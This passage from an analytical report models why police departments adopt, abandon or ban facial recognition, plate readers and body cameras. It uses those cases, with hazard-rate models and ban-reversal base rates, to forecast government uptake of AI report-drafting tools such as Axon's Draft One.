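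The threshold model predicts that almost every department will adopt a nearly free system. Milwaukee is the strongest evidence against this prediction, because its police knew the product and wanted it. Departments that did not take up Clearview's free offer are weaker evidence, because many officers had probably not heard of it.

### What a common price can explain

Suppose that every city faces the same price, c(t), at date t. In the threshold model, city i then has the system and city j does not only when the price lies between their benefits, B(i) and B(j):

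B(i) > c(t) > B(j)

The price of facial recognition determines how many cities adopt it, and the benefits to each city determine which ones do. A price drop across all cities can therefore explain a general rise in adoption. It can explain why one city adopts and a similar city doesn't only if the two gain different amounts from the system.

The explanation also depends on prices continuing to fall, and there is little evidence that they did after 2020. Atlas of Surveillance's *Miami Springs Police Department*, an entry in a database of police technology, lists a three-year Clearview agreement for unlimited users in a small Florida city at $2,995 a year. Fort Wayne had paid $4,000 for a year's use around the time of the trials. In contrast, Atlas of Surveillance's *Texas Department of Public Safety* lists a one-year subscription for $24,000 in 2019 and a five-year contract from 2025 worth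 up to $1,218,516, about ten times as much per year.

The newer Texas contract may cover more users, and Clearview's gallery has grown greatly, so the price for the same quality has probably fallen. But no known price cut coincided with the reversals of 2021 to 2023.

### Whether the benefits differ enough

A defender of the cost explanation can reply that cities that look alike often gain different amounts from facial recognition, because they differ in crime, department size and existing cameras. A large department, for example, spreads the cost of training over more cases.

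Department size matters for some tools. In the 2020 survey of police chiefs, 4 percent of departments in the smallest towns had drones, compared with 45 percent in places with more than 10,000 residents. Plate readers followed a similar pattern. But the smallest towns were the most likely to have body cameras, possibly because federal grants paid for them, and facial recognition varied little with size. Size seems to matter most when a department has to pay for the equipment itself.

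Whitford, Yates and colleagues (2019), in *The Adoption of Robotics by Government Agencies*, used a census of American crime laboratories and found that a laboratory's adoption of robots depended on its budget, the demands of its work and how professional it was. Differences in need and resources can therefore explain why one public agency adopts a technology before another, at least where the public takes little interest in the purchase.

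Existing cameras make facial recognition less expensive to add, which helped Buenos Aires start scanning quickly. But Boston's police turned down face analysis for video software they already had. The strongest evidence that cities weigh costs against benefits is crime, since New Orleans had a far higher murder rate than Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, which kept their bans. However, New Orleans kept facial recognition after crime had fallen.

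A department needs to save only a little detective time to recover the cost of facial recognition. If an hour of a detective's time costs roughly $50, Miami Springs recovers its $2,995 annual cost by saving about 60 hours a year, a little over an hour a week. A town with few photographs of unknown suspects might not save that much, but Milwaukee almost certainly would, even after paying staff to run the searches.

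The reply works for departments that didn't want the technology. It works poorly for those that wanted it and couldn't get permission, because the benefit to the police did not decide those cases. Tempe's mayor agreed that the plate readers helped police and still turned them off. Treating police demand for a technology and permission to use it as separate causes is therefore more informative.

### A model with three states

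On any given date, a city's police either do not use facial recognition, use it, or are under a ban or moratorium. A multi-state model gives each possible move between these states its own hazard rate, q.

| Move | Example | What cost predicts | What politics and law predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use to in use | Towns in Goiás | More likely as the price falls or crime rises | Less likely the more approvals a purchase needs |
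| In use to not in use | Tempe's plate readers | More likely if the price rises or the benefit falls | More likely after a scandal or a court order |
| Not in use to barred | Worcester, Massachusetts | More likely where police would gain little | More likely where voters are hostile or neighbors have bans |
| In use to barred | New Orleans, 2020 | Rare | More likely after a revelation |
| Barred to in use | New Orleans, 2022 | More likely as crime rises | More likely after officeholders change |
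| Barred to not in use | California's body camera limit | No prediction | More likely when an end date arrives |

As *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025) explains, a statistician can let each rate depend on characteristics that change over time. For a move from state r to state s by city i in month t, the rate could be

q(r→s; i, t) = exp(a + b·ln(cost) + d·crime + e·party + f·neighbors + g·vetoes)

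Cost is the money and staff time the city would spend, after any grant. Crime is the number of violent crimes per resident, and party is the Democratic share of the vote. Neighbors is the share of nearby cities that recently made the same move, and vetoes is the number of bodies that would have to approve the move. The constant a and the weights b, d, e, f and g can all differ from one move to another. If g were −0.7 for adoption, each additional required approval would roughly halve the adoption rate, since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5.

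If only cost mattered, b in this equation would be strongly negative for adoption, d could be positive, and e, f and g would be zero. If only politics mattered, b would be zero. The most plausible result is that cost matters for adoption while party and vetoes matter for bans and repeals, which neither explanation covers alone.

An invented example shows the effect of that mixture. Suppose that each year 10 percent of cities without the technology adopt it, and 5 percent of cities using it cancel. Another 1 percent of each group ban it, and 2 percent of cities with a ban repeal it and return to the group without the technology. In the long run, 42 percent of cities use the technology, 33 percent ban it, and 25 percent do neither. If a price cut doubles the adoption rate, use rises to 51 percent, but the share of cities with a ban stays at 33 percent. No price cut can raise use above 67 percent,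 because price in this example does not affect how often councils pass or repeal bans.

In the simplest version of the model, a Markov model, the rates do not depend on a city's history. Reversals clustered between 2021 and 2023, so a realistic version has to let the rates vary with the calendar year or with how long a ban has lasted.

### Obstacles to estimating the model

The equation has a constant and five weights for each of six moves, or 36 numbers in all. Each move needs about 50 events, by the rule of thumb of ten events per predictor. Only adoption and cancellation have enough. There are 22 local bans, divided between cities that used the technology and cities that did not, and one local repeal. Deutscher Präventionstag summarized a study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 that depends on knowing when each city adopted, and the 284 plate reader cancellations have dates.

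More years of data could still change how well each factor seems to explain the cases. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, took 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted and re-estimated the causes of adoption over progressively longer periods. The estimated effects changed in size, direction and statistical significance. Their article also cites research on medical marijuana laws, which at first seemed to spread between ideologically similar states, an effect that disappeared with more years of data. Similarly, causes estimated from the facial recognition bans of 2019 to 2021 would reflect the most willing cities and might not hold for later ones.

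Boston said it didn't use facial recognition although its detectives had requested searches from the state, so a dataset built on official statements would wrongly record it as a non-user. A hidden Markov model handles such errors by estimating a city's true status and the chance of misreporting it together. According to *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025), the method assumes that errors in different observations are independent once the true status is known. Police probably violate this assumption, because a department with a reason to conceal its searches will conceal them every time. Departments in cities hostile to the technology also have more reason to conceal searches, so the party in power could seem to reduce use when it only reduces departments' willingness to admit it.

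An independent measure of facial recognition use, even in a sample of cities, would help. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) proposes studying recorded police radio traffic, in which officers sometimes mention the tools they use, to see whether police stop using a controversial technology after bad publicity. That could work for plate reader alerts, but it would miss a detective who runs a face search from a desk.

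**Bans where nobody used the technology.** Bans will seem to lower adoption even in cities such as Worcester, where the police may have had little need for the software. Mallinson and Jansa discuss "cure" models, which allow for the possibility that some governments will never adopt a policy. Such a model could estimate how many cities will never use facial recognition, but unless the data also measure need, it could not distinguish cities that refuse on principle from cities that don't need it.

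Similar cities are often close together, which makes it very hard to tell whether one copied another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that researchers cannot distinguish influence between members of a network from similarities they already had, unless they measure every relevant similarity or make strong assumptions. The eight bans in Massachusetts have this problem, since the cities had similar voters and the same campaigners.

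Shared events can also be mistaken for contagion, as *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains. Cave Creek turned off its plate readers three hours after Tempe did, but both may have been reacting to the same news of misuse by officers. Adam (2015) reports a related criticism of diffusion research, that governments solving the same problem independently could produce the same pattern of adoptions.

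Law fits half the episodes in the table partly because researchers rarely study a purchase that no court or regulator questioned. Journalists and scholars wrote about San Francisco and Como because something unusual happened there. Debates over police surveillance tools had almost always ended in adoption, according to a 2019 ABA Journal article. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at UC Berkeley, told the magazine that the facial recognition moratoriums were the first she had seen for any surveillance technology. A better sample would start from a list of all police departments and include the towns where nothing happened.

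National records of facial recognition measure different things. Chinese data cover contracts, British police count deployments and faces, Brazilian researchers count projects, and American lists cover laws. Three contracts in a Chinese prefecture are therefore not comparable to three deployments by a British force. The three-state model needs the dates when each agency started and stopped using facial recognition, which none of these records gives for every agency. Researchers can estimate a model for each country and compare the direction of the effects, but pooling the counts would mix differences in policy with differences in record-keeping.

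### Studies of abandoned algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial check on the police cases because it also covers other areas of government and business. It uses news reports, court documents and other public records to build timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms in fields such as health care, hiring, benefits and policing. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. Usually somebody discovered the system or its harms, critics gathered evidence and publicized it, and the owner eventually responded.

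In most of the 24 cases, the organization that made or used the algorithm chose to drop it. Decisions that a court or agency forced under existing law took much longer, often several years. In one Idaho case about home care benefits, the lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts. New laws banning a type of system were quicker. The police cases mostly fit this pattern. Cities and police chiefs ended most plate reader contracts themselves, and New Bedford went from a temporary ordinance to a ban in about two months. Edward Bridges won a ruling 32 months after police scanned shoppers in Cardiff. São Paulo is an exception, because its auditors stopped a purchase before the system existed.

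Johnson and colleagues also found that systems used on people who may not know about them lasted longer than consumer products. That fits the slow response to police face searches, which went on for years in some cities before residents learned of them.

The study is a limited test of the cost explanation because it defined abandonment as a response to harm, which excluded systems that owners dropped for being too expensive. It also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, as with the predictive policing software PredPol. By that rule, Clearview's app and Flock's cameras would both count as abandoned, although thousands of agencies use them.

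Two other studies recorded a wider range of reasons, and their results depend heavily on the source of their cases. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions, legal concerns to 38 and a lack of resources to only four. They then surveyed people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned projects and most often blamed problems in development, such as poor data. The survey is tiny, but the contrast is what one would expect if databases record scandals but not disappointing projects.

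Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, counted 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned. Doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 decisions, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. The threshold model fits these cases better, because an agency that drops an ineffective tool is responding to its low benefit. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans on facial recognition that appeared to come before any use, though Redden and colleagues warned that police in those places might already have tried Clearview.

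### Timing, place and reversal

Cost explains the timing of the long rise in adoption well, since police use spread as accuracy improved and Clearview undercut its competitors. It is a poor predictor of the year in which a particular city acts. Price alone would not have predicted the timing of three changes that followed other events. Chinese agencies bought more in the quarter after unrest, the Met's arrests rose after it published new rules, and many American cities canceled plate readers after news of misuse.

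Need and money explain much of which police departments want a technology, while law and politics explain which of them are allowed to have it, as Toronto's police and the city of Como found. Most local facial recognition bans in the United States were in two states, and most departments without the technology had simply never acquired it. Local politics can also outweigh national news. In 2026, while other cities were leaving license plate reader networks, Baltimore approved a five-year contract for access to plate data worth about $1.46 million, according to Hoodline's *Baltimore Signs Off on $1.46M Deal for Big Brother Plate Tracker* (2026).

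Community opposition alone does not decide which police agencies have facial recognition. In the undated *POLICE Survey* by the trade publication Police Magazine, 13 percent of respondents said their agencies used it, and almost all of those said they had faced opposition. Opposition mattered most where a council, commission or regulator was willing to act on it.

Politics explains the reversals best, and cost explains them worst. The price did not change in New Orleans, and there is no sign that it did in Virginia. Officeholders changed in both places, and crime or lobbying strengthened the case for the technology. Evidence that governments learn from failure is weaker, although Volden found such learning in American welfare policy. New Orleans kept the technology even though its repeal had produced few results. One local repeal and one state replacement are enough to rank politics above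 cost with fair confidence, but not to determine the relative weight of crime, lobbying and elections.

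## Using the record to forecast government adoption of other AI

Politics explains reversals better than cost does, but that finding alone does not give a forecaster a probability. To estimate one, a forecaster can treat facial recognition as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to go the same way. Earlier forecasts of facial recognition itself show how this method can go wrong.

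### What earlier forecasts missed

In 2018 the market research firm Grand View Research projected that the government market for "facial biometrics," which included federal, state and local law enforcement, would grow from $136.9 million that year to $375 million by 2025, according to NBC Boston. That is growth of about 15.5 percent a year.

Even if that was right about spending, it would be weak evidence about adoption, because spending and use can move in opposite directions. A department that switched to Clearview's cheaper app could run more searches while spending less. New Orleans police paid nothing for state searches or for alerts from Project NOLA. A few federal contracts can also dominate total spending. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed one in 2025 worth up to $9.2 million, about 3,000 times the annual price of the Clearview subscription in Miami Springs, Florida.

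Local governments passed 18 bans in the 20 months from May 2019 to December 2020, and many campaigners expected bans to keep spreading. A forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted more than 80 by now, but the total is 22. By July 2022, Biometric Update judged that the trend had stalled and that it was getting harder to predict where facial recognition would be in five years, or even three. That month a technology commission in Long Beach, California, was asking for a moratorium, but the city never adopted a ban.

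A forecaster in 2022 could have made the opposite mistake by extrapolating from Virginia and New Orleans, which had just replaced their bans, and predicting that most of the others would end. Yet 21 of the 22 local bans appear to survive. Both errors come from assuming that a rate measured during a wave will last.

Forecasting platforms, where people give probabilities for questions that a stated rule later settles, also have trouble with counts of bans, because the count depends on the source. A question about how many American local governments would have banned facial recognition by the end of 2022 would have settled at 17 using EFF's list and 21 using Fight for the Future's, although nobody disputed any council's vote. A better question would cover one law and one date, such as whether Boston's council will repeal its ban before 2030.

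### Five things to find out

The forecaster first has to define adoption. In 2022, 263 local police departments in Florida had access to a face search system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs. That is one adopter if adoption means buying a system, or 263 if it means having access to one. Either definition is valid, but a forecast can't be scored unless it specifies one.

The next step is to list everyone who can block adoption, including people outside the agency's chain of command, and note what happens if they do nothing. In Italy, live facial recognition stayed illegal because no one acted, whereas police in most American cities can buy what they like unless someone intervenes.

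At this point, price can also determine whether a purchase needs a vote, which the threshold model leaves out. The forecaster should compare the price with the amount that staff may spend without one. If a city's limit were $50,000, its police could sign an agreement like Miami Springs's three-year Clearview contract, about $9,000 in all, without telling the council, but a contract like Tempe's $80,000 one for plate readers would need approval. A vendor that cut its price from $60,000 to $40,000 would then also remove the council's chance to block the purchase.

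A government may not need to make a new purchase to get a feature that comes with an existing contract. Clackamas County, Oregon, proposed combining its agreements with the body camera maker Axon into one ten-year contract for Tasers, cameras, training and software. Commissioners would vote once on products that could change many times before the next vote. The county could leave on 30 days' notice if it lost the funding.

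The last thing to forecast is the chance that a scandal or court ruling ends use. Plate reader cancellations give one base rate, roughly 3 percent of agencies a year from January 2025 to October 2026. But more than half that many cancelled in August 2026 alone, so the average understates how many agencies can cancel in a bad month. There is no similar rate for court rulings because nobody has counted the systems that no judge ever examined.

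### How often bans end

For a city that already has a ban, the forecaster needs a reversal rate, which is the number of bans that ended divided by the total time bans were in force. If 20 bans had each stood for five years, they would total 100 ban-years, and two repeals would give a rate of 2 percent a year.

With only two repeals in 100 ban-years, the true rate could be quite different from the observed 2 percent a year. If repeals happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, and the 95 percent interval is about 0.2 to 7 percent a year. At the lower rate, there would have been only a 2.5 percent chance of two or more repeals, and at the higher rate, only a 2.5 percent chance of two or fewer.

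The real counts give lower or higher rates depending on what counts as an end.

| What counts as an end | Ends | Ban-years | Rate per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of a local ban (New Orleans) | 1 | 136 | 0.7% | 0.02% to 4% |
| Also replacement of a state ban on police use (Virginia) | 2 | 143 | 1.4% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Also a new exception to a state ban (Vermont) | 3 | 138 | 2.2% | 0.4% to 6% |
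| Also expiry (California and Baltimore) | 5 | 142 | 3.5% | 1% to 8% |

The third row has fewer ban-years because it counts Vermont's ban only until legislators loosened it. The first row is the right one for a forecast about a city. At the central rate of 0.7 percent a year, a given ban has a little under a 4 percent chance of ending within five years, and at the top of the interval the chance is about 18 percent. Even at the central rate, the chance that at least one of the 21 surviving bans ends within five years is about 54 percent.

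The last row also counts expiries, which depend on whether legislators renew a moratorium. California and Baltimore let theirs expire, but Italy has renewed its moratorium twice.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the bans are not independent. Eight were in Massachusetts, where one statewide campaign or court decision could affect all of them. The repeal rate may also have changed over time. Local bans added up to about 54 ban-years before 2023, with one repeal, and about 82 since then, with none. The apparent decline could be chance, since even at the earlier rate there was about a 22 percent chance of no repeals in those 82 years.

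### Body cameras as a second reference class

Body cameras spread much further than facial recognition among the same police departments. A review by ICJIA, an Illinois state agency that studies criminal justice, found that about 32 percent of American agencies had given cameras to at least some officers in 2013, 47 percent in 2016 and 62 percent in 2020.

Henry, Rojek and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to 2,500 agencies in early 2025 for *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*. Of the 699 that replied, 91.6 percent had cameras, but agencies without them may have been less likely to answer. If the agencies that didn't reply had cameras at the 2020 rate, the overall share would be about 70 percent.

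Cost largely explains why some agencies have no cameras. Of the 59 agencies without them, 46 cited the price of the cameras and 34 the price of storing the footage. Only three cited a lack of support from officers or residents. Grants helped small departments, and one federal program has given more than $23.7 million to 850 of them, an average of about $28,000 each. Some states passed laws requiring cameras by a certain date, so laws can speed up adoption as well as stop it.

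Need and money did not fully explain adoption even for body-worn cameras. Nix, Tregle and Todak (2020) surveyed 665 municipal police executives in 2018 for *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing* and found that agency size, region and the makeup of the local population were all associated with having cameras.

The threshold model fits body cameras better than facial recognition, mainly because few people who could refuse the cameras wanted to. Police valued the footage as evidence and as protection against false complaints, and reformers wanted it for accountability. Nine in ten agencies with cameras thought their prosecutors strongly supported the program. Some agencies could still drop their cameras because of cost, since 70 percent of agencies worried about paying to manage the footage.

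### AI that drafts police reports

The same body cameras are now used for a newer product, Axon's Draft One. An officer selects a recording, and the software transcribes the audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person report, which the officer then edits (ACLU, 2024). A police sergeant in Oklahoma City who usually spent 30 to 45 minutes on a report got a draft in eight seconds, though only a handful of departments were trying the idea at the time (Fortune, 2024).

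Two years later, police use of AI to write reports was still far from universal. A "small but growing number" of Michigan departments used it in September 2026, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). Staff shortages were a main reason for their interest, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Officers in several New Jersey towns also relied on it, while other departments waited for rules and proof, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

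**Defining adoption.** A department may not know how much it uses an AI report-writing tool. EFF notes that when Politico asked seven agencies in September 2024, administrators could not identify which reports contained AI-written text. EFF also reviewed public records itself and found that it was often impossible to tell the software's words from the officer's. A forecast can therefore count a department as an adopter if it has approved the tool and pays for it or gets it in a contract, regardless of how many reports officers write with it.

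Prosecutors can effectively block AI-written police reports, which is an unusual power. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office for the Seattle area told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. According to *Generative Suspicion* in Criminal Legal News, the office's memo cited a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a scene. EFF (2024) reported that the office did not rule the technology out for good, calling it "one we are not ready to accept". Prosecutors cannot cancel a police contract, but police save no time by writing reports with AI if prosecutors will not accept them.

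State legislatures have so far set conditions on AI-written police reports, as most did on facial recognition. Utah passed a law in March 2025 that requires police to disclose when a report was written with AI, and California passed one in October that also requires them to keep the first draft, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025).

Draft One comes with the top tier of Axon's bundle, so a council that approved cameras may never vote on it. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes this as the company's main advantage, because officers already wear the equipment and don't need to be persuaded to carry a new device. In 2025 Axon booked about $750 million for its AI Era Plan, a package of its AI products, or a tenth of its total bookings. More than 500 agencies were using Axon Assistant, a related tool that works through the camera,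 within months of its launch. That would be about 3 percent of American agencies if all of them were in the United States.

In Heber City, Utah, AI police-report software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The story spread around the world in January 2026, and the department kept using AI but added more review, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). An error that absurd is easy to catch and forgive. The reactions so far don't show how departments would respond to a more serious scandal, such as a wrong detail that helps convict an innocent person.

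Low benefit may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and did not keep it because it saved no time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Henry and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ian Adams and others with the same result in its title, that AI "does not improve police report writing speed". Both tests are old for this technology, but an officer has to check a draft however good the model is, which takes time.

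Multiplying the percentages for the conditions an agency must meet gives a rough forecast of AI drafting use at the end of 2030. Each percentage is a judgment about the agencies that met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has body cameras | 70% | 80% | 90% | The 2020 and 2025 surveys |
| Has a contract that includes drafting | 30% | 50% | 80% | About 30% of Axon's customers had premium plans in early 2026 |
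| Turns it on and keeps it | 60% | 80% | 90% | Heber City kept it and Anchorage did not |
| No prosecutor, law or scandal stops it | 80% | 90% | 95% | Seattle-area prosecutors; plate reader cancellations |
| Share of all agencies | 10% | 29% | 62% | |

The four conditions are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest, so the true range is probably a little narrower than 10 to 62 percent. The second condition affects the result most, and it depends on how Axon and its rivals package their products, which studying councils or courts would not help to predict. A forecaster who wants to improve the estimate would do better to read contracts before studying local politics.

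Department size matters too. About three quarters of American agencies have fewer than 25 officers and very few technical staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. They can hardly test such a product themselves, so they will tend to take whatever comes with the cameras or wait for a larger neighbor to try it.

### Cheaper models and slower organizations

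The forecast of 29 percent by 2030 looks low given how fast the price of AI is falling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

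In the threshold model, with the spread of s = 1.5 from the earlier invented example, a 13-fold fall in price each year would take adoption from 5 percent of agencies to 53 percent in one year and 96 percent in two. Body camera adoption rose from 47 to 62 percent in four years, which in the same model corresponds to a price that falls about 13 percent a year.

Part of the difference is that a department pays for software, storage, training and support rather than benchmark scores, and computing may be a small part of the bill. If computing were a tenth of the price, a 13-fold fall in its cost would cut the price by only about 9 percent, and later falls would hardly change it.

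In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how quickly AI affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, arguing that use lags behind invention by decades in areas where safety matters.

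The record of official adoption is closer to the view that governments take decades to adopt AI. Public opposition kept Milwaukee's police from getting free facial recognition licenses, and Como kept its finished cameras switched off because no law authorized their use. But "decades" is too slow for technology that police can buy on a cheap contract, since the share of larger agencies with license plate readers more than tripled in about ten years.

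Unofficial use follows price much more closely than official adoption does, as it did during Clearview's free trials. General AI models make such use easier, since the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. An officer could draft reports on a home computer with no vendor, contract or log. Prices can therefore fall quickly while organizations adopt slowly, which would widen the gap between what officials have approved and what their staff do.

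Capable AI could shorten some delays by speeding up the organizations themselves, for example by writing the procurement documents and privacy assessments that take staff months. It would not prevent refusals like those by Tempe's council and the Italian data protection authority, which were not caused by a shortage of staff time. Capability also still limits some uses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including the two strongest, on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

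### Whether facial recognition is too unusual a case

Facial recognition is biometric, its errors have fallen heavily on Black people, and it has been in the news for years. Most government AI, such as software that summarizes documents or sorts applications, has none of these features. The record of such a controversial technology may therefore make governments look more hesitant about AI in general than they are.

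The biometric part of this objection is strongest in Europe. Italian law kept Como's face recognition cameras off but did not stop the city from buying plate readers, so a forecast of whether Italian governments will adopt AI for drafting reports should give the Como case little weight. The distinction between biometric and other AI matters less in the United States, where plate readers lost far more contracts than facial recognition lost cities, even though they identify cars.

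Race clearly mattered to some of the bans, especially the one in Minneapolis after George Floyd's killing. Without a similar grievance, a campaign against another tool would probably win fewer outright bans. But governments also give up systems that have little to do with faces, and only 18 of the 61 such cases Redden and colleagues counted were facial recognition bans.

Visibility is the weakest part of the objection. Most face searches happened at a desk, and residents of New Orleans and Milwaukee learned of them only after years of use. AI report drafting also happens out of public view, but the reports go to court, where defense lawyers have strong reason to look for mistakes. Scandals over report drafting are therefore more likely to start in a trial than on a street, which gives prosecutors and judges more influence and councils less.

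The dispute over how typical the bans are makes little difference to a national forecast. The 22 local bans cover about one in 900 American municipalities, though several are large cities. Even if AI report drafting led to as many bans, the national share of adopters would barely change. The dispute matters a great deal for a forecast about Cambridge or Oakland, where the same councils, campaigners and surveillance ordinances are still in place.
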